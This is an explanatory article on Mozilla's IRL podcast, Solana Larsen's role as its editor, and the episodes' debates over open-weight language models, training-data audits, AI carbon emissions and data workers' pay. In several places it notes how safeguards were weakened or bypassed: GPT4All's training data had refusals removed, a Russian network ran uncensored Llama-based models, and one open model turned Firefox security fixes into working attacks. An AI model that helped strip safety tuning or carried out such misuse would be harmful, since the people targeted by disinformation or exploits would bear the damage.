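# Mozilla's IRL podcast on generative AI, open source and profit: Solana Larsen's work as editor since 2023

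## Who made these seasons, and what was Larsen's part in them?

*IRL: Online Life Is Real Life* is a documentary podcast about how the internet shapes people's lives offline. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, started it in 2017. Veronica Belmont hosted the first three seasons and Manoush Zomorodi the next two, according to Mozilla's *About IRL*. In 2022 Mozilla relaunched the show with a sixth season, all of it about artificial intelligence. The season was a special edition of Mozilla's Internet Health Report, a yearly compilation of research on what helps and harms the internet. The new host was Bridget Todd, a writer and speaker who also makes the podcast *There Are No Girls on the Internet*.

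Solana Larsen, a Danish-Puerto Rican journalist in Berlin, edited that season and the one after it. She was previously managing editor of Global Voices for seven years, which reported in many languages on blogging, social media and online censorship. Hendrix (2026), in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*, writes that Larsen worked at Mozilla from 2016 to 2025 and spent most of that time editing the Internet Health Report.

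### Season 7 and its vocabulary

Season 7 ran for five episodes between 10 October and 5 December 2023. Its theme was "people over profit", the idea that an AI system should be judged first by what it does for the people it affects, and then by what it earns.

The first episode, *With AIs Wide Open*, is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In training, a model learns a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source AI" means AI released so that others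 can use, study, change and share it, but people disagree about how much a developer must publish for a model to qualify.

The episode discusses training data through dataset audits, in which people outside the company that uses the data check it for harmful, private or biased content. One of the guests, cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, does these audits.

*The Humans in the Machine* is about data workers, whom companies pay to label, write, record or screen the material that trains AI. *Lend Me Your Voice* features language communities that build speech recognition from their own recordings. In *Crash Test Dummies*, regulators and researchers discuss how to slow down mass experiments with AI on the public. *The Art of AI* is about consent and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video, such as an LLM).

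### Who did what

Mozilla credits Todd as host of Season 7, Larsen as editor and J. Bob Alotta, who ran Mozilla's global programmes, as executive producer. Mozilla's Insights team, directed by Kasia Odrozek, led the editorial direction, and the podcast company Pacific Content led production. Webby Awards' *IRL* (2024), the season's entry for an internet prize, lists the same names and roles. The entry for the previous season, Webby Awards' *IRL*, differs mainly in also listing a researcher, Stefan Baack.

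| | Season 6 (2022) | Season 7 (2023) | Season 8 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Bridget Todd | Bridget Todd | Bridget Todd |
| Editor | Solana Larsen | Solana Larsen | Not named in the announcement |
| Executive producer | J. Bob Alotta | J. Bob Alotta | Not named in the announcement |
| Outside producer | Pacific Content | Pacific Content | PRX Productions |

Larsen's title of "editor" almost certainly refers to shaping the show's content rather than cutting the tape. Pacific Content's staff specialized in production and sound design, while Larsen was on the team that decided what the show was about. An editor in that position helps choose the subjects and guests, orders the argument, and debates the wording of scripts. Larsen did at least the last of these, as Todd has described.

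That is a lot of influence, but it has limits. The guests and Todd are responsible for what they say on air, even where Larsen may have helped write Todd's lines. Neither list of credits includes a scriptwriter, so nobody outside the team can tell who came up with which lines of narration. Choosing the stories was also a group effort. When an interviewer asked Todd in 2022 how she had picked them, she said it wasn't all her and credited Larsen and a team of writers and researchers at Mozilla.

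Hendrix writes that Larsen "led two seasons" of the show, which is a stronger claim than "edited". The phrase comes from the new employer's announcement of Larsen's hiring, and such announcements tend to describe people's past work generously. Still, it fits the credits for two seasons, the sixth and seventh.

### What Larsen has said about AI

In Mozilla's (2023) announcement of Season 7, Larsen said it too often feels as if "we have lost control of the internet" to the interests of Big Tech and Big Data, "and now Big AI". She said the season speaks to "trailblazers who are reclaiming power over AI to put people first".

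"Big AI" is Larsen's term for the few large companies that dominate AI, by analogy with Big Tech. The phrase implies that AI is repeating the concentration of power that already happened to the internet, and so calls for the same kind of resistance. Larsen offered no evidence for this in the announcement, which was hardly the place for it. She spoke of control and power but did not mention profit, whereas Alotta, quoted just above her, said that people around the world were "challenging the norm of profit first". The two complaints overlap but are not the same, because a non-profit or a government could hold far too much power over AI without earning anything from it.

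Larsen discussed the season again, this time without Todd, on *Practical AI*, a podcast for people who build AI systems. Changelog's *Solana Larsen* dates the episode 14 November 2023 and gives its title as "AI trailblazers putting people first". The hosts, Daniel Whitenack and Chris Benson, centred their description of the episode on the "Big AI" quotation and presented the conversation as a discussion of stories from the season.

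Larsen had explained her thinking at much greater length on the same programme in August 2022, when she and Todd appeared together to discuss Season 6. The transcript, Practical AI's *AI IRL & Mozilla's Internet Health Report*, has no speaker labels, but it is often clear who is talking because the speakers address each other by name or refer back to what the other has just said.

In one long answer, for instance, Larsen argues that the air of magic around AI "really serves the people who use it to exert power", and that asking for transparency is partly a way to get rid of it, so that ordinary people can find out how a system works and what they can do about it. We know the answer is Larsen's because Todd, who speaks next, ends by agreeing with "all of the points that Solana just made".

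Todd recalled that while she and Larsen were working on the wording of the scripts, Larsen told her that "we don't like to say AI does this, or the technology does that". As Todd retold it, the reason was that people program the technology to do what it does, and a sentence with "AI" as its subject leaves those people out. Todd said the remark had stuck with her.

This is a good rule for scripts. For example, it changes "The algorithm cut her pay" to "the company cut her pay, using an algorithm", which makes clear whom to ask about it. The reason given for the rule is weaker for LLMs. Developers choose the data, the training method and when to release the model, but they don't write its behaviour line by line, and it sometimes surprises them. The rule still holds if it is about who decided to build and release the model, rather than who wrote each instruction. A year later, an unsigned Mozilla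 post introducing Season 7 made a similar point: "A million human decisions and actions shape AI outcomes." The post also promised precise wording, such as "transparent" when the makers meant transparent. It is unclear whether Larsen drafted any of the post.

Larsen also explained how the podcast and the Internet Health Report divided the work in 2022. (The remark is attributed to her because Todd had just asked for her thoughts.) The report covered the question "Who has power over AI?" with charts and compiled research on who controls the technology, dominates it and makes money from it. The podcast featured people who were doing something about these issues, under the question "What can be done?"

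Season 7 set out to find people with solutions, so its stories can't show how common or how successful such people are. The report gave that wider picture alongside the podcast in 2022, but apparently not in 2023. Mozilla's *Solana Larsen*, a page listing her work there, has a 2022 edition of the report and then Season 7, with no new edition in between.

Larsen recognized a version of this problem. In the same answer she warned that plenty of people will say an AI system is good for Africa or good for women, that "it's not always true", and that more people, including those the systems affect, need to help judge such claims. She said she might not be a data scientist or an engineer, but if a system is harming her, "then I know something about it that you maybe don't". She wanted developers to give people a way to share that knowledge with them, even if it was only a helpline.

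Two more of her answers anticipate Season 7 fairly directly. Asked how a team can foresee harmful uses of what it builds, Larsen questioned the idea of one product for everybody, because developers often imagine a user who looks a lot like them. Her example was image collections for diagnosing skin disease, which consist almost entirely of pictures of white skin, so systems built on them fail for other patients. She asked why there has to be one big dataset and why communities shouldn't build their own. The speech recognition episode of Season 7 explores more or less the same question at length.

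In the other exchange, about blame, Todd admitted to ordering from Amazon and Uber Eats while trying not to think too hard about it. Larsen replied that "it shouldn't be on the end user" to sort this out, and that improvement would take regulation and shared responsibility. Her view is slightly at odds with the end of a later post, where Mozilla urged listeners to use their own "decision making power to help reclaim the internet".

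All of this was before ChatGPT. Larsen's examples in 2022 were delivery platforms, facial recognition and medical images, and what she said there doesn't imply a view on whether developers should release the weights of a powerful language model.

### Mozilla's interest in the answers

Mozilla began in 1998 as a community open source project and still refers to that origin when describing itself. It is also partly a business. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which does what the organisation calls its "market-based work", and Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* lists an investment fund and an AI research lab among Mozilla's other parts. Mozilla therefore builds and invests in the kind of alternatives to the biggest companies' AI that Season 7 praises.

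Mozilla was open about wanting the show to persuade. In its Shorty Awards entry, *IRL*, it wrote that a key part of the podcast is "to show that alternatives to the Big Tech status quo exist", and was pleased that the show had helped it co-host a policy event in Washington with people from Congress and the White House. Mozilla said its policy, advocacy, product and marketing teams all had input into the editorial direction. In the 2022 interview, one of the two guests (the transcript doesn't make clear which) described many of the people on the show as "what we would consider heroes", which is how campaigners, rather than journalists, usually talk about their sources.

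Some guests also had ties to Mozilla. Mozilla identified Birhane in the show notes as a "Mozilla advisor". Kathleen Siminyu, who appears in the speech recognition episode, was a machine learning fellow with Common Voice, according to the notes to Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice*. Common Voice is Mozilla's project for collecting voice recordings. Mozilla did not disclose these ties consistently. The launch announcement introduced Birhane as a cognitive scientist and one of *TIME* magazine's 100 most influential people in AI, but did not mention the advisory role.

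These ties don't make the guests wrong. Birhane's case for letting outsiders inspect training data depends on what the inspections find, whoever she advises. The ties matter more for how guests are chosen, because an organisation that looks for guests among its own advisers and fellows will tend to hear its own assumptions repeated. Mozilla also wasn't the only organisation with an interest in the subject. The first episode also features Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Andriy Mulyar, founder of the startup behind an open source chatbot. Both companies benefit if openness wins.

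### Who edited Season 8?

The public record does not say. PRX, the American public media organisation that made the season with the Mozilla Foundation, announced it in June 2025 with Todd as host and no editor. The closing credit of the trailer, Mozilla's *We're Back! IRL Season 8* (2025), goes to the two organisations alone, and Mozilla (2025) published notes on the four episodes that name the guests and Todd. (One of those guests, Jen Caltrider, had led Mozilla's own product reviews, so that habit continued.)

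Larsen very probably did not edit Season 8. Hendrix credits her with two seasons, and Seasons 6 and 7 account for both. re:publica's *Solana Larsen*, her speaker biography for a 2025 conference, describes her as the podcast's lead editor "until recently". She left Mozilla sometime that year, but it is unclear whether she left before work on Season 8 began.

The part of Mozilla that made the earlier seasons had already closed by then. In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and, as Silicon Republic reported, closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions. Global programmes was Alotta's division and, according to *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* in It's FOSS, included the Internet Health Report unit. Neither Larsen nor Mozilla has publicly said why she left, so a link to the closure is plausible but unconfirmed.

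Mozilla's blurbs for Season 8 are weak evidence that someone other than Larsen may have shaped the season. They include "AI lives in my city" and "AI may be able to talk to animals", the sort of sentence Larsen had told Todd to avoid. But blurbs are not scripts, and Mozilla's publicity for Season 7 had similar lapses, such as "AI is booming".

Larsen continued to work on the subject after leaving. At the 2025 conference she joined a panel on AI commons, meaning AI that communities build and govern together. The organisers billed such AI as an alternative to Big Tech's "one-model-fits-all" approach. In August 2026 she became managing editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy.

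## Should powerful language models be open to everyone?

Todd put roughly this question to four guests in Mozilla's *With AIs Wide Open* (2023), and their answers addressed two different questions. One is whether outsiders may inspect how a developer made a model, especially its training data. The other is whether anyone may download the weights and use them however they like. A developer can allow either without the other. Todd ended by calling open source communities that put people ahead of profit "crucial to unlocking the positive potential of generative AI", as one would expect from a show made by Mozilla, but the first guest was much less sure.

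### Harris and Mulyar on misuse

David Evan Harris managed teams that kept harmful content off Facebook and then researched responsible AI for Meta, which laid him off in 2022. He said he had a long history with open source, but that thinking about Llama, Meta's family of LLMs, had been "a real turning point". Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use. Harris feared that a sophisticated threat actor, such as an intelligence agency, could use it for disinformation on a very large scale. He also warned about bias in bank lending and wanted reviewers with no stake in shipping a product.

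An intelligence agency with good engineers and a big budget also has the least need for a free model, since it could build or steal one. Llama 2 wasn't the best model available, either. SemiAnalysis gives its largest version a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap depends on the tests, though. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that the model was nearly level with GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and school mathematics but far behind in coding. Propaganda doesn't require much coding, so Llama 2 was probably good enough for it.

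The better reason to worry is that a company can't supervise how people use a model once it releases the weights. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT and close their accounts, but Meta can't see what someone does with Llama 2 on a private server or take the weights back. Human raters checked the chat version's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and Meta held back one mid-sized model because it hadn't had time to test the model enough. But the testing was only in English, and Meta also released the base models, which had no safety tuning.

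Andriy Mulyar, co-founder of the startup Nomic, described an attack much like the one Harris feared. Someone could pick 10,000 people before the 2024 US election, look up their Facebook profiles and send each of them a customized chatbot that pretends to be human, at almost no cost. But Mulyar drew the opposite conclusion from Harris. He argued that the technology "isn't going away", so people have to learn to live with it, and that they should focus on preventing a world where a company like OpenAI "owns all the pipes for the information flow".

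Nomic's answer was GPT4All, a program that runs compressed LLMs on an ordinary computer with no internet connection, so that nobody else sees the prompts. In *GPT4All*, a paper that Mulyar co-wrote, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) explain how they made the first model. They sent about a million prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo in one week of March 2023 and saved the answers. They removed malformed answers, very short ones and refusals, which left 437,605 pairs of prompts and answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on these pairs took about eight hours and cost about $100. This alternative to a few big companies therefore depended at first on the work of two of them, OpenAI and Meta.

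Removing the refusals also left the new model with few examples of how to refuse. By the time of the episode, GPT4All offered many models, only some of them fine-tuned not to offend, and Mulyar acknowledged a backlash. Anand and colleagues name harmful content, such as instructions for bioweapons, as the main danger of open models, but they consider it worse to leave the technology to a few "increasingly secretive research groups". They don't estimate either risk, so a reader who worries more about bioweapons than about companies such as OpenAI controlling the technology has no reason to change their mind.

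Harris and Mulyar agree on most of the facts but disagree about what withholding the weights would achieve. If someone else will publish an equally good model within weeks, one company's restraint does little except help the companies that keep their models closed. Restraint gives people a lot of time to prepare if an equally good model is years away.

The 2024 elections went better than either of them feared. In December 2024, Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. This is weak reassurance, because Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure and fact-checkers don't see private conversations with chatbots, where Mulyar expected the trouble.

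Harris's scenario has since come true on a smaller scale, though nobody has shown that it swung an election. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a state-backed Russian network of fake news sites was running its own uncensored models instead of relying on Western AI services. The models were based on Llama 3, whose weights are free to download.

### Birhane on training data

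Abeba Birhane's complaint about Llama was nearly the opposite of Harris's. Meta had called the model open source, so Birhane first checked the paper's section on data and found "just one tiny, small paragraph in that giant paper".

The Llama 2 paper's section on training data is one short paragraph, followed by a sentence that points to further analysis. Touvron and colleagues write that they trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, that none of the data came from Meta's products, and that they tried to remove data from certain sites with a lot of personal information. They don't name any of the sources. They published some results from an analysis of the data, but Meta did that analysis itself.

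Meta had disclosed more about its training data five months earlier. The paper on the first Llama listed the data sources and the share of each, although Meta then gave the weights only to approved researchers. When Meta later opened up the weights, it stopped naming the sources.

Birhane said this matters because models copy the biases in their data, the data can include private information, and companies that keep it secret can use material they have no permission to use. She said her own audits had found child abuse, genocide and a great deal of explicit pornography. Todd added that one audit had led to the retirement of a leading image dataset "after decades of use". The audit did lead MIT to withdraw 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, but the dataset was then only about fourteen years old.

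Later findings strongly support Birhane. In a late 2023 study, Birhane, Luccioni and colleagues compared two versions of LAION, an open collection of links to captioned images that developers use to train image generators. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger version, which suggests that bad material doesn't necessarily get diluted as a dataset grows. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a version with more than five billion images, included over a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The non-profit behind it took the dataset down and published a cleaned version the following August.

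Stanford's researchers could find those images because LAION had published its list. Outsiders can't run the same check on OpenAI's or Meta's training data. But publishing the list also let anyone download it and the images of abuse, and copies remain even if the publisher withdraws the original.

Birhane asked for "some level of openness", conceded that bad actors can misuse what everyone can download, and said there is always a balance to find between open and closed. Her argument supports giving auditors access, but it doesn't commit her to Mulyar's position on weights. This difference is easy to miss because the episode presents both guests as supporters of openness.

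### Luccioni's spectrum

Sasha Luccioni, who returned to the show in 2025, objected to the idea of two camps. She said openness is a gradient, and the right degree depends on the model, the data and the use. Todd then listed what a developer can open up: code, datasets, documentation, weights and terms of use.

| | Llama 2 | BLOOM | GPT4All (first model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for running it | Code for the model and for preparing the data | Training code |
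| Training data | Closed, sources unnamed | 223 of 498 parts open to all; researchers can apply for the rest | Fine-tuning data open; the Llama model underneath is Meta's |
| Weights | Open in three sizes | Open | Open |
| Documentation | Long on safety tuning, very short on data | Detailed, including the data | Short but specific |
| Terms of use | Meta's own licence, commercial use allowed | Responsible AI License, which forbids listed harmful uses | Research only, because of Llama's licence |

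All three have open weights, and they differ most on data. Llama 2 shows that a company can give away a model without letting anyone inspect its training data. BLOOM shows that developers can allow inspection without releasing all the data to everybody. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that they published the parts that licences, privacy risks and agreements with the data's owners allowed, and invited researchers with a relevant project to sign up for access to the whole. A developer could share data this way and keep the weights closed, but none of the three did, so we can't tell from the table how well that would work.

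BLOOM was built by BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face helped start, and trained on a French public supercomputer. Todd said the collaboration had 1,000 people from 60 countries. Le Scao and colleagues report over 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, of whom hundreds contributed directly. Luccioni said that all these people made the model "much more representative of society". It covered 46 human languages, and fluent speakers helped choose the sources. But English made up about 30% of the data, while the whole Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, made up well under 0.1%.

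Three weeks after the episode, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, timed for the British government's AI safety summit. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The statement again treats access and scrutiny as one demand. The LAION case provides good evidence for scrutiny but little evidence on whether everyone should have the weights.

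### What counts as open source AI?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. Developers must release the weights and the code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but they can keep the data itself private. Critics replied that nobody can properly study or change a system without its data. Supporters answered that if developers had to release the data, privacy and copyright law would rule out almost every useful model.

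By the initiative's own reckoning Llama 2 fails, and BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence. The trouble with BLOOM's licence is that it forbids harmful uses, and open source licences may not restrict what people use the software for. Harris had recalled in the episode how he and a friend once discussed open source licences that would rule out military use. BLOOM's developers tried something similar, and it cost them the name. (It would hardly have stopped an intelligence agency either.)

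The definition has not changed what most companies publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them comes with the "data recipe" that the definition asks for. The ten criteria it prints as "the OSI definition" are the initiative's older rules for software, which don't mention training data. The report also uses "open" to mean downloadable weights, despite having "open source" in its title. This is a bit careless for an organisation that promised precise wording in 2023. Full disclosure is possible, at least with public money. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss consortium that released its weights, data and training code.

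### Five hundred flights

Luccioni researches the environmental impact of AI. Todd reported that she said training GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, emitted as much carbon as 500 transatlantic flights.

The episode's figure of 500 flights is right if a flight means one passenger's seat, but wrong by a factor of around a hundred if it means a whole plane, as most listeners will have pictured. The episode doesn't specify which it means. Published estimates for GPT-3 are between about 500 and 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so each flight is roughly a tonne, which is one passenger's share. Other writers also count by passenger. The Earth & I (2023) equates BLOOM's 50 tonnes to about sixty flights by one individual between London and New York, and Crimmins (2025), in *ChatGPT produces the same amount of CO2 emissions as 260 flights*, converts about 261 tonnes into 260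 flights. The consultancy Cutter counts whole planes, and equates a similar amount to two or three full Boeing 767s flying from New York to San Francisco and back.

Luccioni's own figures for BLOOM are much lower. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated that powering the chips during training produced 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on 433,196 kilowatt-hours from a local supply that emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. Equipment that was switched on but idle added 14.6 tonnes and manufacturing the hardware added 11.2, for a total of 50.5.

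Open models do not always have low training emissions. Llama 2 also has open weights, and Touvron and colleagues estimate that training the whole family emitted 539 tonnes. That took about three times as much electricity as training BLOOM and caused about 22 times the emissions. Most of the difference arises because BLOOM was trained on the French grid, which runs largely on nuclear power. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes and attributes this higher figure to its assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used.

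In the episode, Luccioni instead argued for the value of reuse. She compared open source to buying second-hand clothes and altering them, because "you're not constantly starting from scratch". Fine-tuning GPT4All, for example, took eight chips about eight hours, or about 64 chip-hours, whereas Meta needed 184,320 chip-hours to train the Llama 2 model of the same size.

Reusing a model saves the energy of training a new one, but openness may increase the energy used to run models. When Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on rented servers for 18 days, about three quarters of the energy went to keeping the model loaded and ready. If a thousand organisations each keep a private copy loaded, they use that energy a thousand times over, while a busy shared service spreads it across many users. Small models that people run on a laptop, as with GPT4All, mostly avoid the problem.

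The GPT-3 figure was also out of date by October 2023, because GPT-4 had come out in March. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts GPT-4's training at about 15,000 tonnes, some thirty times as much. That can only be an estimate, since OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4. Outsiders also can't check carbon emissions unless developers disclose more, which they could do without releasing any weights.

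### Open-weight models in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one measure of how much time developers gain by holding back weights. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

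Most other measures are a little higher. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. This suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. These comparisons all leave out models that companies have built but not released.

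So closed development seems to keep a new capability out of open models for two to ten months. The delay was longer in 2023. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. Mulyar was right that the technology would not go away, but a few months can still matter if defenders use them to fix weaknesses that a new model can exploit.

Mulyar's hope that more than a handful of companies would build AI has been less fully met. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. These developers are mostly large companies, not volunteers like BigScience's. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the "3T class", meaning around 3 trillion weights, while the first GPT4All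 had 7 billion. Hardly anyone owns a computer that can run Kimi, although anyone may download it.

People's main worry about misuse has also shifted from disinformation towards hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so an attacker can read a fix and work out which vulnerability it closes. Mozilla still favours open models and notes with evident relief that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

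Moonshot tried a compromise between releasing its model unaltered and withholding it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it by removing cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights.

Leaving material out of the training data should last longer than teaching a finished model to refuse, because users have less to unlock. Someone with the missing material and enough computing power could still fine-tune it back in. Outsiders have Kimi's weights, so they can test how well it hacks, but they can't tell from the weights what Moonshot took out or what it missed. For that they would need to see the training data, which Birhane asked for in 2023.

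## Can AI be built without putting profit first?

People outside the company that builds an AI model supply much of what goes into it, such as labels, recordings, scripts and songs. Season 7's guests mostly agreed that these people get too little in return and too little say in how companies use what they provide. They disagreed about what to do. One guest sues companies, several organise workers or artists, and others run businesses that are meant to treat people better.

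### What labellers earn

Richard Mathenge led a team in Nairobi that read and labelled text so that ChatGPT would learn not to produce graphic sex and violence. The outsourcing company Sama employed the team, and Mathenge realised only later which product the work was for. In Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*, he said that the text became obscene after a week of training, and that Sama did too little when he asked for psychiatric help for the team. When the project ended, his colleagues were out of work and too traumatised to find new jobs.

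Junior workers earned less than $2 an hour, and Todd said Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what it paid them. *TIME* magazine, which first reported the story in January 2023, gave the price as $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the price also covered team leaders, quality checkers and infrastructure. If Sama had paid the labellers $5 an hour, it would still have had $7.50 for everything else. Sama hasn't published the costs that would show whether that would have been enough.

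Mathenge wanted OpenAI to deal with workers directly instead of through middlemen, so that it would hear about such problems. Direct employment would also remove the legal defence that Meta is using in Kenya, where it argues that the moderators suing it were never its employees, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Karya's figures

Safiya Husain co-founded Karya, which pays people in India, many of them in rural areas, to record and label data. It guarantees 400 rupees an hour, about $5, which Husain said was around 20 times the local minimum wage. She said Karya could still make "around a 30 to 40% profit".

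The figure of 20 times is about right against India's national wage floor of 178 rupees a day, or about 22 rupees an hour. But many states set much higher minimums. In Delhi, Karya's rate was closer to five times the minimum for unskilled work, which is still very good for data work.

What people earn in a year also depends on how many hours they work. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Karya had paid 65 million rupees to 30,000 people since 2021. That averages about 2,200 rupees each, or five to six hours' pay at the guaranteed rate. Karya probably gave most of them a welcome windfall rather than a job.

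More unusually, Karya pays workers again when it resells their data. Husain said that a company can sell one dataset up to ten times, especially if it contains speech, and that most people who produce the data never find out. Karya keeps a list of contributors and their bank details, and pays them after each resale.

Husain didn't say what share of a resale the workers get, so the prices in this example are invented. If a buyer pays 600 rupees for the data from one hour of work and the worker gets 400, the company keeps 200, a margin of 33% before its other costs. If nine more buyers pay the same price, total sales reach 6,000 rupees.

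| Worker's share of each resale | Worker's total for the hour | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 rupees | 5,600 rupees |
| 10% | 940 rupees | 5,060 rupees |
| 50% | 3,100 rupees | 2,900 rupees |
| Two thirds (the original wage again) | 4,000 rupees | 2,000 rupees |

If the worker isn't paid for resales, they get less than 7% of the total, even at Karya's high wage. A 10% share of resales would more than double the worker's pay and barely reduce the company's share. So for a dataset that sells often, the resale terms matter more than the wage.

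Datasets may rarely sell that often. A client that commissions data may want exclusive rights to it, in which case Karya can't resell it. By the time of the episode, Karya had sold or resold about 4,000 hours of data, which brought repeat income to "a couple hundred" of its more than 30,000 workers, or fewer than one in a hundred.

Husain said a for-profit company could pay as well as Karya does and "still have happy investors". Karya isn't a real test of this, since *TIME* described it as a non-profit. Husain also wanted "legally binding ways" to guarantee workers a share of resales, so she apparently didn't expect other companies to copy Karya voluntarily.

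### Who controls a language's recordings?

Better pay would not satisfy everyone. Around 2018, a language technology company began offering speakers of Indigenous languages $45 to $90 an hour for recordings, many times what Karya pays, without specifying how it would use them. Todd reported in Mozilla's episode on speech recognition that Keoni Mahelona, chief technology officer of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, considered the offer extractive.

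Te Hiku had decades of broadcasts on tape, and transcribing each hour of interviews took its staff at least three hours. To automate the work, it asked dance troupes, canoe-racing teams and other groups to read short sentences aloud. It collected over 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used the recordings to train Deep Speech, Mozilla's open source speech recognition engine. The readers gave their time, and Te Hiku built them an app that corrects learners' pronunciation.

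Te Hiku calls itself the guardian of the data, not the owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence requires people to ask permission before reusing the data, so that the community can decide who benefits. Mahelona compared data to land, saying that Māori had already lost the land and that data was about all they had left that could be taken.

A licence can't stop a company from finding other recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on over 600,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours of te reo Māori. Some of Te Hiku's data scientists, who weren't fluent speakers, tried it and thought it was "scarily good". A language expert at Te Hiku then found that it was very bad. The case illustrates a point Larsen made in 2022, that the people a system affects need to help judge it.

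Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on its own recordings, and the result was better than its previous model. It could do this because OpenAI had released Whisper's weights, so Te Hiku benefited from a kind of openness it doesn't offer others. I don't think that makes Mahelona a hypocrite, because OpenAI could give Whisper away without losing much, while Te Hiku's recordings are its only advantage. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku uses, reported that Te Hiku's model transcribed te reo Māori with 92% accuracy.

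Kathleen Siminyu's work on Kiswahili followed the opposite policy. Mozilla's Common Voice lets anyone use its recordings, which helps local developers but also the largest companies. Volunteers were hard to find because people had heard that everyone in AI was getting rich and asked about pay, which the project did not offer. Startups struggled to raise money because investors asked why they should fund Kiswahili speech recognition when Whisper already covered the language.

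Siminyu said African developers were therefore discussing licences that would share data with local startups but not with Big Tech. Mozilla moved some way in this direction in 2025, when it launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can set their own conditions for using their datasets.

Larsen had looked for stories for this episode on Mozilla's forum. In *Hi! Seeking stories for Mozilla's IRL Podcast*, she told readers to assume "that Common Voice will be mentioned", so Mozilla's project had a place before she had chosen the stories. But she also asked for controversies worth highlighting, and the episode covered the unpaid volunteers and Big Tech's use of open data, both awkward subjects for Mozilla.

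Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher from Trinidad and Tobago, doubted whether better speech recognition was a good goal. For a year, whenever Amazon's Alexa got her words wrong, she went along with the mistake. If she asked for an alarm at 5:30 and Alexa set it for 5:50, she got up at 5:50. These mistakes were only a nuisance, but she pointed out that American courts use similar technology to transcribe hearings, and prisons use it to detect aggression.

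Lawrence once thought the answer was to train these systems on more accents. Then, on a trip home, she remembered that people in the Caribbean had used Patois so that colonial authorities wouldn't understand them. Giving companies the recordings they need to understand a dialect also gives them power over its speakers. She called this a conundrum and had not resolved it when she died a few weeks after the interview.

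### Workers with and without leverage

Hollywood's writers got further than most of the other guests because they could strike. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, did so for five months in 2023. Van Robichaux, a comedy writer, had served on the working group that imagined how studios might use AI to undercut writers. He said in Mozilla's *The Art of AI* that he expected a studio to say AI had written a script, and then hire someone cheaper to fix it. He wasn't very worried that AI would replace writers outright.

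The contract closed that loophole. AI couldn't count as the writer of a script, and a writer who turned AI text into a screenplay was paid as if the work were original. Studios couldn't force writers to use AI, and writers needed a studio's permission to use it. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts. The contract expired in May 2026.

Krista Pawloski had much less to bargain with. She works full time on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and universities post small jobs such as labelling images. Clients can reject finished work without giving a reason, and enough rejections can lower a worker's approval rating until they can't get any more jobs.

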